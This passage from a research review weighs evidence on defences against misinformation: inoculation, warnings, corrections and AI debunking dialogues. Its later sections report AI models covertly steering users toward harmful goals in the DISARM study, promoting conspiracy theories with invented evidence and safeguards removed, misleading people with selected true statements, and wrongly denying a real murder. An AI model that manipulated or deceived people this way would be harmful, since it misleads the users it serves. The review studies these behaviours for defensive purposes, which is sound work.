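Subtracting the percentages gives the right answer here, since the gap is 40 points both before the warning and for the merely suspicious reader. But the gap can mislead when people start out cautious. A reader who flags 29 per cent of false posts and 5 per cent of true ones also has a sensitivity of 1.09. If this reader lowers the threshold for flagging and now flags 60 per cent of false posts and 20 per cent of true ones, the gap grows from 24 points to 40, even though the reader is no better at telling true posts from false ones.

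In 2023 the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used this theory to challenge the evidence for inoculation games. They re-analysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using curves that compare correct and wrong flags at every threshold. When the true and false items were comparable, players called more of both false and did not become better at telling them apart. Four other teams repeated an earlier experiment on *Bad News* with more true tweets in the test. The game reduced belief in true tweets as much, or almost as much, as in false ones.

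In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) applied the same theory to a much larger dataset of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable content. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford calls their analysis a direct rebuttal of the earlier one and quotes their conclusion that inoculation improves this ability "without inducing response bias".

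The larger analysis gives a better estimate of the average effect, but it does not fully resolve the critics' objection. Their result held where true and false items were comparable. Adding more experiments does not address this if many of them compare lurid false posts with dull true ones, because a reader who only became wary of lurid posts would score better on such a test. Two members of the larger analysis's team, van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, have also worked on inoculation for years, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the analysis with closely matched items.

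A trial in 12 countries suggests that the improvement can be real but very small. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested people on true and false statements, some supporting climate action and some favouring delay. Inoculation focused on accuracy improved their judgment of false statements favouring delay by about 0.11 standard deviations. It made practically no difference to their judgment of the other three kinds, so there was no sign that they had begun to doubt true statements.

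Some of the suspicion in other studies may come from how researchers test people. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, accepts that some prebunks make ambiguous but real news seem slightly less reliable. It adds that scepticism can also rise because a study includes too many false items, which gives participants good reason to expect them.

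Other defences can also make people more sceptical. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation or bias, and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page and then rated true and false statements from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

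In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six also lowered belief in the true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. Only the fact-checks clearly improved Americans' ability to tell the two apart. In Poland, four versions reduced belief in true statements, and one kind of news coverage made people worse at telling true from false. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically significant. Hoes and colleagues did not test inoculation, so their results do not contradict those of Simchon and colleagues. Their results do show that a general warning about "fake news", with no example to learn from, can do harm.

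The harm from added suspicion depends on how common false posts are. Suppose that 5 posts in a feed of 100 are false. Before the warning, the reader in the table flags 3 of the 5 false posts and 19 of the 95 true ones. After the warning, a reader who is only more suspicious catches less than one extra false post on average and wrongly rejects about 14 more true ones. A reader with better judgement catches just as many false posts without rejecting any more true ones.

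Hoes and colleagues make this argument about the public as a whole, since most people see far more reliable news than misinformation. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* summarises work by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues as showing that bias more often leads people to doubt something true than to believe something false. A defence that increases general suspicion would therefore lead people to doubt more true information, which is already the more common mistake.

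### Warning people about AI as a source

If AI systems write much of a campaign's material, a defender might try to protect people by teaching them to distrust AI-written text in general. Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,223 Americans (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, 2025). Participants read a misleading article, generated by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the second experiment, the article included invented experts and statistics. Some participants first read a passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and make up evidence.

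The passage lowered general trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on people's views about the economy. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no measurable effect either. Naming ChatGPT rather than a human as the article's author also made no significant difference.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers did not know enough about the subject to find the flaws. A reader may know that AI systems invent statistics and still not know whether a particular statistic is invented.

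The second experiment also tested a 77-word correction shown after the article, which did reduce the article's influence. People who received both the warning and the correction gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had not read the misleading article. The experiment does not prove that corrections work better than warnings, because the difference between the correction alone (0.36 standard deviations) and the warning alone (0.25) was not statistically significant. With only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the warning.

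The outcome measure was also unusual. Participants rated claims, for example that lower taxes for companies and high earners would ultimately benefit all of society. Many people held that view before reading anything by ChatGPT, and a warning about AI gives them no reason to drop it.

Warnings worked better in another experiment, which used a factual subject. In *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, 400 people read either a misleading AI-written article about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen or a neutral one. A warning about AI as a source reduced the misleading article's influence, and a version with an educational activity reduced it more, but neither removed it. Together, the experiments suggest that warnings about AI have a small effect on what people believe and a more consistent effect on how much they trust AI. The same warnings could therefore make people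 distrust a defender who uses AI openly.

### Warnings during a manipulative conversation

These warnings all rely on people noticing the manipulation themselves. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that points it out as it happens. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on an everyday matter such as managing money. The researchers had told the chatbot to secretly steer people towards a harmful goal, such as making riskier financial decisions.

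About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small label under each manipulative reply identified the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic might be influencing them and what hidden goal it might serve. A summary showed how many of the replies so far had been manipulative.

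Participants rated the harmful belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They moved 15.3 points towards it without the warnings and only 3.3 points with them. The 12-point difference is half a standard deviation, a much stronger effect than a general source warning had in the experiments by Spearing and colleagues. A warning is easier to use when it points to a particular phrase as someone reads it.

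Warned participants challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent of their messages, and about 40 per cent of the messages showed no resistance. People who argued with the substance of the advice tended to shift less, although they may have been harder to persuade anyway. The researchers had told the chatbot to back off when someone resisted. A more determined manipulator might have pushed harder, so the 12 points could overstate the protection people would get outside the experiment.

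The greatest obstacle to using such an interface is that its warnings came directly from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic and hidden goal before writing each reply. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was hardly better than chance, at between 0.01 and 0.11. The interface would therefore need the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot, and the organisers of a hostile campaign would have no reason to cooperate.

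The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so the warnings were always justified. A detector that makes mistakes would attach some warnings to fair advice, and nobody knows how many people would then reject that advice.

General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups once the researchers revealed the deception, so the warnings were not the only cause. But the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who saw the warnings.

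### How long the protection lasts

Researchers know much less about how long a warning works than about whether it works at first. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies, 35 of which measured the effect immediately. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that the effect of inoculation games decays exponentially if players do nothing to strengthen their memory, so a constant share of the remaining effect disappears in each period. If half were lost every two weeks, for instance, a 10-point effect would shrink to 5 points after two weeks and to just over 1 point after six.

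Trials differ on how long the effect of a warning lasts. In the trial by Linegar and colleagues, the effect on belief in rumours shrank by more than a third in one to three weeks, although the estimates are too imprecise to establish a rate of decline. In the Instagram trial, the treated and control groups were still 22 points apart after five months. However, the second quiz probably reached different people from the first, and fewer people answered it in the treated group than in the control group. Those who did answer may have been the most interested in the subject.

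A simple message may also be easier to remember. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research showing that short inoculations against a single tactic give narrower protection than those that cover several, but the protection lasts longer.

The obvious remedy is a booster, which repeats the warning or uses an exercise to refresh people's memory of it. Leder and colleagues tested this approach in two laboratory experiments by adding exercises with feedback to inoculation games, and players became better at telling misinformation from real news. The result is promising because the exercises improved judgement as well as memory. But exercises take more effort than watching a 19-second video, and the people who complete them voluntarily may not be those who need them most.

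Repeating a warning is riskier when it works mainly by making people suspicious. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again after a week, the messages no longer reduced belief in either false or true statements. Repeating them throughout an election campaign would probably reduce belief in both again. A defender should therefore test how a warning affects belief in true content as well as false before deciding to repeat it.

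## Do corrections work, and are AI conversations better at them?

In most experiments, people who read a correction believe the false claim less than people who do not. The reduction is usually modest, often fades within weeks and seldom changes how people vote. Conversations in which an AI responds to a person's own reasons for believing the claim have produced larger reductions, and in one study the effect lasted two months. Tests of why these conversations work suggest that the evidence the AI supplies matters more than the conversational format.

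### What ordinary corrections achieve

Nathan Walter and colleagues (2020) pooled 30 studies of political fact-checks and found a small average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. For corrections of false claims about science, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín (2023) found an average effect of 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, disputes the science result. Such averages also hide a lot of variation, because they can mix detailed rebuttals of obscure claims with brief denials of claims people care about deeply.

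Trials that use one design in several countries are easier to interpret. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered false beliefs by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most effects were still measurable more than two weeks later.

John Carey and colleagues (2022) got less hopeful results when they tested fact-checks of COVID-19 claims in the United States, Britain and Canada. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs at first, but the effect did not last, even among people who saw more than one. People probably kept seeing claims about the pandemic between surveys, so the corrections had more to compete with.

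For about a decade, many researchers feared that corrections could strengthen false beliefs, which became known as the backfire effect. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction saying it had not. In 2019, Wood and Porter reported testing corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and finding no backfire on any of them. Corrections may still backfire with particular people, but a defender has little reason to withhold an accurate one for fear of this.

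Studies more reliably find a continued influence effect, in which people keep using a claim in their reasoning after accepting that it is false. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the gas cylinders when explaining the fire. They did so less often if the correction came with another cause, such as arson.

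A denial that offers no other explanation leaves people with only the false claim to explain what happened. After the Bondi Junction attack, for example, saying only that the student was not the killer would have left people wondering who was.

Research on conspiracy theories suggests the same. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, covers 273 effects measured in 56 samples with 27,996 people. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, the meta-analysis found that checking a theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. Offering another explanation of the event could also make a message more persuasive. Effects were larger when the arguments addressed the same belief that was measured, so a rebuttal of vaccine myths would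 probably do little to reduce belief in other theories.

### Corrected facts, unchanged votes

People can accept a correction and still support the politician who made the false claim. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2020) showed Americans fact-checks of statements Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign, including claims about crime. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but hardly changed how favourably they viewed him.

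Oscar Barrera and colleagues (2020) found much the same in France. They showed voters misleading claims about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right presidential candidate, and also gave some of them the correct figures. The figures improved voters' knowledge but did not reduce support for her. The researchers suggest that any discussion of immigration, accurate or not, drew attention to the issue she was campaigning on.

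Voters can have sensible reasons for not changing their vote after accepting a correction. A voter may like a candidate for ten reasons, and a fact-check removes only one of them. Other voters never relied on the claim and repeated it only because it suited their side. Correcting beliefs may therefore not be enough for a defender who wants to protect an election result from false claims.

Corrections look more promising when the defender's main concern is the belief itself. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) report a lasting increase in Republicans' belief in election integrity in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*. Confidence that officials count votes honestly is an attitude, but it depends closely on factual claims about fraud, which evidence can correct.

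### How a debunking dialogue works

Most corrections are written once for everybody. Believers in the same theory may hold it for quite different reasons, though, and a general rebuttal can miss the one that matters to a particular reader. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, thought that this might explain why earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had achieved so little. They had an AI answer each person individually, in four steps:

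1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they believe, and the evidence that convinced them.
2. The AI condenses this into one statement, and the participant rates their belief in it from 0 to 100.
3. The AI, which has the person's reasons and rating, argues against the theory over three rounds of conversation. This took 8.4 minutes on average.
4. The participant rates the same statement again.

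The control group talked to the AI, GPT-4 Turbo, about something unrelated. Both groups were Americans who had rated their theory at 50 or above.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief in each treated group fell by about a fifth, for example from 80 to 64. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Nearly three in four treated participants still leaned towards believing the theory, but with less confidence.

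The standardised effects, 1.15 and 0.79, are much larger than the 0.29 average for ordinary fact-checks, but part of the gap comes from how they are calculated. Dividing the 16.8-point drop by 1.15 gives a standard deviation of only about 15 points, which is small because everyone in the sample started in the upper half of the scale. With a standard deviation of 25, the same drop would be an effect of 0.67, still more than twice the average for fact-checks.

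The study stands out most for how long the effect lasted. Costello and colleagues surveyed participants from the first experiment again after 10 days and two months, and found no significant return towards the original belief. About 14 per cent did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

The dialogues reduced belief in political conspiracy theories as well as in older, familiar ones. Belief fell by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and by 11.8 for theories about COVID-19. It fell much less, by 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4), among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. It fell more among people with greater trust in AI and in institutions. A defender would therefore have the least effect on people who are most attached to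 a theory and most suspicious of the source of the correction.

### Problems in the 2024 data

In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about the study. Phelan explains that the researchers had not screened participants exactly as the article described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported the problems to the journal themselves and said the corrected results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

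*Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, posted in September 2026, contains the corrected files. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of the 2,190 first reported, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent. Independent repetition is stronger evidence than a reanalysis by the same team. Nyhan, who was not involved in the study, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

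### Facts matter more than conversation

Unlike an ordinary correction, an AI dialogue is personal, polite and long, contains a lot of evidence, and comes from a machine that may seem impartial. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature at a time to see whether the dialogue's effect shrank.

| What the researchers changed | Did the effect shrink substantially? |
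|---|---|
| Told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | No |
| Presented the exchange as a debate | No |
| Told the AI to inform rather than persuade | No |
| Roughly halved the length of the AI's replies | No |
| Replaced the dialogue with one message tailored to the person | No |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning | Yes |

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin et al., 2025) reports a related experiment with 955 participants. The AI's arguments also worked on people who believed they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on people deferring to a machine.

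The first row of the table matters for anyone who wants to use the method openly. Participants in the 2024 study knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers presented it as neutral and hid its aim, so the study counts as covert persuasion. The newer result suggests that a defender can state the aim in advance and lose little of the effect.

The first experiment could have missed small differences between versions. The researchers planned it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a version that was half as effective, so one that was a fifth less effective could easily have looked unchanged. The comparison between the dialogue and the single message was more precise, because each group had more than 330 people.

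The single message also takes less effort, since the AI writes only one reply and the reader has only a few paragraphs to read. In the prebunking trial by Linegar and colleagues, a chatbot likewise did no better than an article. An AI's main advantage may be its ability to find the relevant evidence for almost any claim within seconds, which no human fact-checker can do. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be as persuasive as the AI if they had comparable evidence at hand.

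Tailoring a correction to a person's values, the kind of tailoring closest to manipulation, doesn't seem to work better than tailoring it to the information behind their claim. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of AI dialogue on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Both reduced belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and neither did significantly better than the other.

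### What committed believers object to

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, doubt that experiments of this kind alone can explain persuasion. They read the published transcripts of the 2024 dialogues to find out why some participants resisted. The most committed believers often dismissed the chatbot as naive. One accused it of taking anything "written out or told to you as the truth". Another said they were slower than the chatbot to accept official sources as proof of openness.

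More evidence of the same kind would not help people who reject its sources. Wardle and colleagues argue that people have different ideas about what an AI is, whom it serves and how it knows things, and that an average effect hides these differences. They also warn that a failed conversation could strengthen a resistant person's belief.

These objections are compatible with *Just the Facts*, because evidence can be what persuades the average participant even if the people who refuse to listen to it do so out of distrust.

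### Conspiracy theories about events only days old

An AI debunking conspiracy theories about the moon landing or the attacks of 11 September 2001 can draw on decades of investigations. But influence campaigns often exploit events about which little is known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking dialogues under those conditions, after two shootings in the United States.

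The first experiment began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024. It included 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the attack, for example that it was staged. The second took place six to eight days after the murder of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042 people with conspiratorial views about the killing. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance only for the second experiment. Doing so prevents them from choosing the most favourable analysis afterwards.

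Half the participants, chosen at random, had a conversation of at least five rounds with a Google Gemini model instructed to argue against their theory. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, with links to news reports. The remaining quarter debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Neither event was in the model's training data, so the researchers wrote it a briefing that separated confirmed facts, rumours that investigators had already disproved, and open questions, such as the gunman's motive. In the Kirk experiment, the model could also search the web to verify facts.

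The table shows the difference the debunking dialogue made on scales from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

| Measure | Trump: against unrelated chat | Trump: against fact list | Kirk: against unrelated chat | Kirk: against fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the person's own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2* | −7.5 | −5.9 |
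| Belief in hidden or undisclosed factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4* | −0.1* | +5.1 | +2.2* |

The comparison with the fact list is the most useful for a defender, because a police force or news organisation would normally publish a list of facts. The difference between the columns shows that the list lowered belief in the person's own theory by only about 1 point, compared with about 7 for the dialogue. Unlike the list, the dialogue was tailored and designed to persuade, and it was also longer, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. *Just the Facts* suggests that a single tailored message might have produced most of the effect.

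The effect was roughly half the size of that in the 2024 study. This would be expected if debunking is harder with little evidence, although the studies also used different models and different tests of who counted as a believer. The effect did not differ reliably between Republicans and Democrats. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue did not change support for political violence, but support was already low, at about 12 out of 100 in the control group.

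More people dropped out of the debunking dialogue than out of the other groups. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the dialogue, compared with 3 who left the chat about pets and none who left the fact list. If those who left were the least willing to change their minds, the effect would look larger than it was. To account for this, the researchers assumed that no one who left had changed their mind. Under a harsher assumption about who had left, the dialogue's advantage over the fact list in the Trump experiment was no longer clear, but all the significant results in the Kirk experiment remained significant.

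It is also not always an improvement when people believe less in "hidden or undisclosed factors". The motive of the man who shot Trump was unknown at the time and remains unclear, so someone who thought the public had not heard the whole story was right, even if there was no plot.

### How the AI argued without many facts

Costello, Rabb and colleagues classified each sentence the AI wrote by its method of persuasion and compared the results with dialogues about older theories. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motive, the share of sentences using facts and reasoning was 9.7 percentage points lower. Three other methods took up more of the conversation:

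- urging caution while little is known, by 7.2 points;
- directing people to credible sources, by 6.2 points;
- asking questions that make people examine their own reasoning, by 5.2 points.

In one example, the model asked what kind of evidence would support or challenge the person's suspicions. In another, it pointed out that incomplete information about an event is not evidence of a cover-up. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in that case the model argued much as it did about old theories, but it more often mentioned the harm that conspiracy theories do to victims and public debate.

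A defender could have argued this way in the first hours after the Bondi Junction attack. The researchers suggest that the approach can work because evidence for a new theory is as scarce as evidence against it, and people are not yet attached to the theory. But the dialogues began at least three days after the shootings and used a carefully prepared briefing, whereas the rumour about the student did its damage within 17 hours.

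A model can also advise people to wait for the facts when their suspicion is correct. The experiments could not test this because neither event is known to have involved a plot. Costello, Rabb and colleagues accept that some unfolding events will be real conspiracies, and hope that debunking would fail in those cases, at least when evidence of the conspiracy is available.

### Did the effect carry over to later events?

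In the follow-ups, the researchers asked about a later event to test whether the dialogue had made people less receptive to conspiracy theories in general. They did not ask again about the original theories, so the follow-ups do not show whether the 7-point drop lasted.

Two months after the first attack on Trump, police caught a second gunman on his property. Of the original believers, 270 answered questions about this new event. Those who had taken part in the debunking dialogue were less likely to say that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth, with an odds ratio of 0.52. If 40 per cent of the control group had said so, about 26 per cent of the dialogue group would have. The result was similar for the belief that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

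The Kirk follow-up was larger and registered in advance. About a month after the dialogues, 872 people answered questions about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan. The main test found no detectable effect on conspiracy belief about the attack, which was 0.5 points lower in the dialogue group, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, a difference that was barely significant, and no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

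A further analysis found that about 12 per cent of the change in a person's belief about the Kirk murder also showed up in their beliefs about the church attack, and 19 per cent in their beliefs about other popular theories. This is a correlation within the sample, and Costello, Rabb and colleagues call it only suggestive.

The Kirk result deserves more weight because the sample was three times as large and the researchers had committed to the test beforehand. The events themselves may also explain why the results differ. A second attempt on the same man's life invites the same suspicions as the first, so arguments from the earlier dialogue would still apply. The church attack had little to do with Kirk, and fewer people suspected a plot there. On this evidence, a defender should expect to start again with each new event unless it closely resembles the last.

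### When the AI correction is wrong

In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the AI told people that Kirk had not been murdered, even though it had a briefing about the murder and could search the web. About half of the 1,982 people in the full sample were assigned a debunking dialogue, so this is roughly 3 per cent of those conversations. Leaving them out barely changed the average effects. For a public service, the error would be far more damaging than the average suggests, because one screenshot of an official chatbot denying a famous murder could support the theories the chatbot was meant to correct.

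Errors seem much rarer on older subjects. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker judged 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims in the 2024 study to be true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false. The contrast supports the view, drawn from the Grok case, that an AI is least reliable just after an event.

Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT judge political news headlines, half true and half false, and showed its verdicts to participants. ChatGPT correctly labelled 90 per cent of the false headlines, but it gave uncertain verdicts on most of the true ones and labelled some of them false. On average, its verdicts did not improve participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human-written fact-checks did.

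The harm came when the AI wrongly called true headlines false, which made people believe them less, and when it said it was unsure about false headlines, which made people believe them more. When people could choose whether to see the AI's verdict, those who chose to see it were more likely to believe false headlines. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people who choose to see a verdict may differ from those who do not.

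The ChatGPT model in that experiment is now several generations old, and newer models with web search should recognise more true headlines. The test design is still right for new systems because it includes both true and false headlines.

A friendly manner can make errors harder to notice. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the answers helped users become more sceptical. If one plain, tailored message with sources corrects a belief about as well as a dialogue, it may be safer, because readers can check the sources and are less likely to be swayed by a friendly manner.

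### From conspiracy theories to state propaganda

Researchers have tested AI dialogues on beliefs that hostile states promote. Hopkins and colleagues studied people who believed in election fraud, and the most convinced changed their minds most. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,224 people in which the dialogues weakened belief in these theories, another old staple of propaganda. In both studies, the participants already held the belief and could say why.

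Answering a state's propaganda is a somewhat different task. In 2020 Todd Helmus and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed Facebook users real memes that Russia had aimed at Americans. Revealing the source made users less likely to "like" the memes, and the effect was clearest among those who followed right-wing news. The study tested source labels rather than corrections, and many of the memes made no factual claim to correct.

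That limits how far the results on conspiracy theories carry over. An AI can respond to a claim that Ukraine's president bought two yachts in the same way as to a theory about the moon landing, because there are owners, dates and sale records to check. It can't do the same with a steady stream of posts suggesting that Ukraine is corrupt and the war hopeless, because each post may be partly true and the conclusion is a political judgement. An AI can supply missing facts in such a debate, but if people then agreed less with the conclusion, that would not show that the AI had corrected an error.

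Hostile states can use the same technique. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI dialogues can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

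## Does the side that tells the truth persuade better?

The truthful side persuades better only under certain conditions. In a single conversation, an AI that is free to invent evidence can raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it can lower it. The truthful side does better if both sides have to keep to accurate claims, or if people hear the two sides argue. But a hostile campaign has no reason to keep to accurate claims, and a defender cannot make people listen to both sides.

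### An AI arguing for and against the same theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues compared how well AI debunks and promotes conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75, because committed believers and sceptics differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. They then randomly assigned each person to talk with an AI that argued either for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages before rating their belief again.

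The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief.

| Experiment | Model | Promoting dialogue | Debunking dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 (814 people) | Standard GPT-4o | about +12 | about −13 |
| 3 (818 people) | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

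In the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence, and arguing for a conspiracy theory and arguing against it did not differ significantly in effectiveness. One participant in the first experiment wondered whether the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI cited supposed classified documents and supposed laboratory tests that found metals in the air. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99, and they ended by calling on everyone to stand up against the spraying. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no measurable difference in the second experiment, because the standard model promoted theories just as readily.

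The fourth experiment assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2), all with their developers' usual safeguards. The instructions again allowed invented evidence. Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted falsehoods when asked, but GPT-5.2 mostly did not. A developer can therefore build a model that usually refuses, but this offers limited protection while a campaign can use a different model.

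None of the four experiments had a control group that discussed something unrelated, so although the gap between the promoting and debunking groups is reliable, how much each kind of dialogue contributed to it is less certain. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points anyway, for instance, the true effects in the first experiment would be a rise of 15.6 and a fall of 10.1. The finding that promoting and debunking were equally strong is therefore only approximate.

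### What the truth constraint changed

The third experiment added a truth constraint, an instruction that limits an AI persuader to accurate claims. It weakened the conversations promoting the theory in two ways. In about 15 per cent of them, the model did not really argue for the theory. It often began to, then argued against it as it set out the facts, and belief fell by about 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, belief still rose by roughly 8 points, about 3 points less than debunking lowered it in comparable conversations. Much of the constraint's benefit thus came from the model changing sides, so a model that argued its assigned side more reliably might be less affected.

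The comparison between the second and third experiments has weaknesses. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one or the other, and participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average. They also did not register the third experiment separately in advance. But debunking worked about equally well in both, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the whole result.

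The result is encouraging for a defender because the requirement to be truthful weakened the debunking dialogue little, if at all. But a real attacker would not accept the same constraint, so a truthful defender who moves people by 11 points would face an opponent who moves them by 12 to 14. On these figures, a defender can be honest and still persuade people, but should not expect honesty alone to win.

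### Where the truthful side did better

Debunking moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7 per cent that far. Promotion more often produced small and moderate shifts. This suggests that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon one. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because participants started at about 55 on average and had slightly more room to fall than to rise.

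Corrections also worked well. After a promoting dialogue, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, then had another AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its level before the promoting dialogue. Belief also ended below its original level in the second experiment.

A defender outside the laboratory would find this hard to match. The correcting AI had the full transcript and the instructions given to the first AI, and it spoke to people minutes after they learned of the deception. A real defender rarely knows what someone has heard, and may reach them weeks later or not at all.

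The truthful side's third advantage was in what people said they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. The researchers scored each post from −50 (strongly against the theory) to +50 (strongly for it) and multiplied the score by the likelihood of sharing. Debunking had a much stronger effect on this measure than promotion did. These were only stated intentions, but they matter because a campaign depends on people passing its claims on.

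Other results favoured the promoter. Debunking worked less well, relative to promotion, on people already inclined to believe in conspiracies, who are also the people a defender most needs to reach.

Participants in the first two experiments also liked the promoting AI more. In the first, they rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the debunking AI, and found it more informative and less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the promoting AI supported an idea people already found partly credible, while the debunking AI challenged it. The paper's pooled analysis reports the ratings differently from the individual studies, so participants' preference for the promoting AI is less certain than that AI's effect on their beliefs.

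### Misleading people with true statements

With the truth constraint in place, the promoting AI's claims scored 90 out of 100 on an automated fact-check, compared with 91 for the debunking AI's, yet the promoting AI still raised belief. The likely explanation is paltering, which means misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements. According to the paper, an AI can do this by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting true claims side by side so that they imply a false conclusion.

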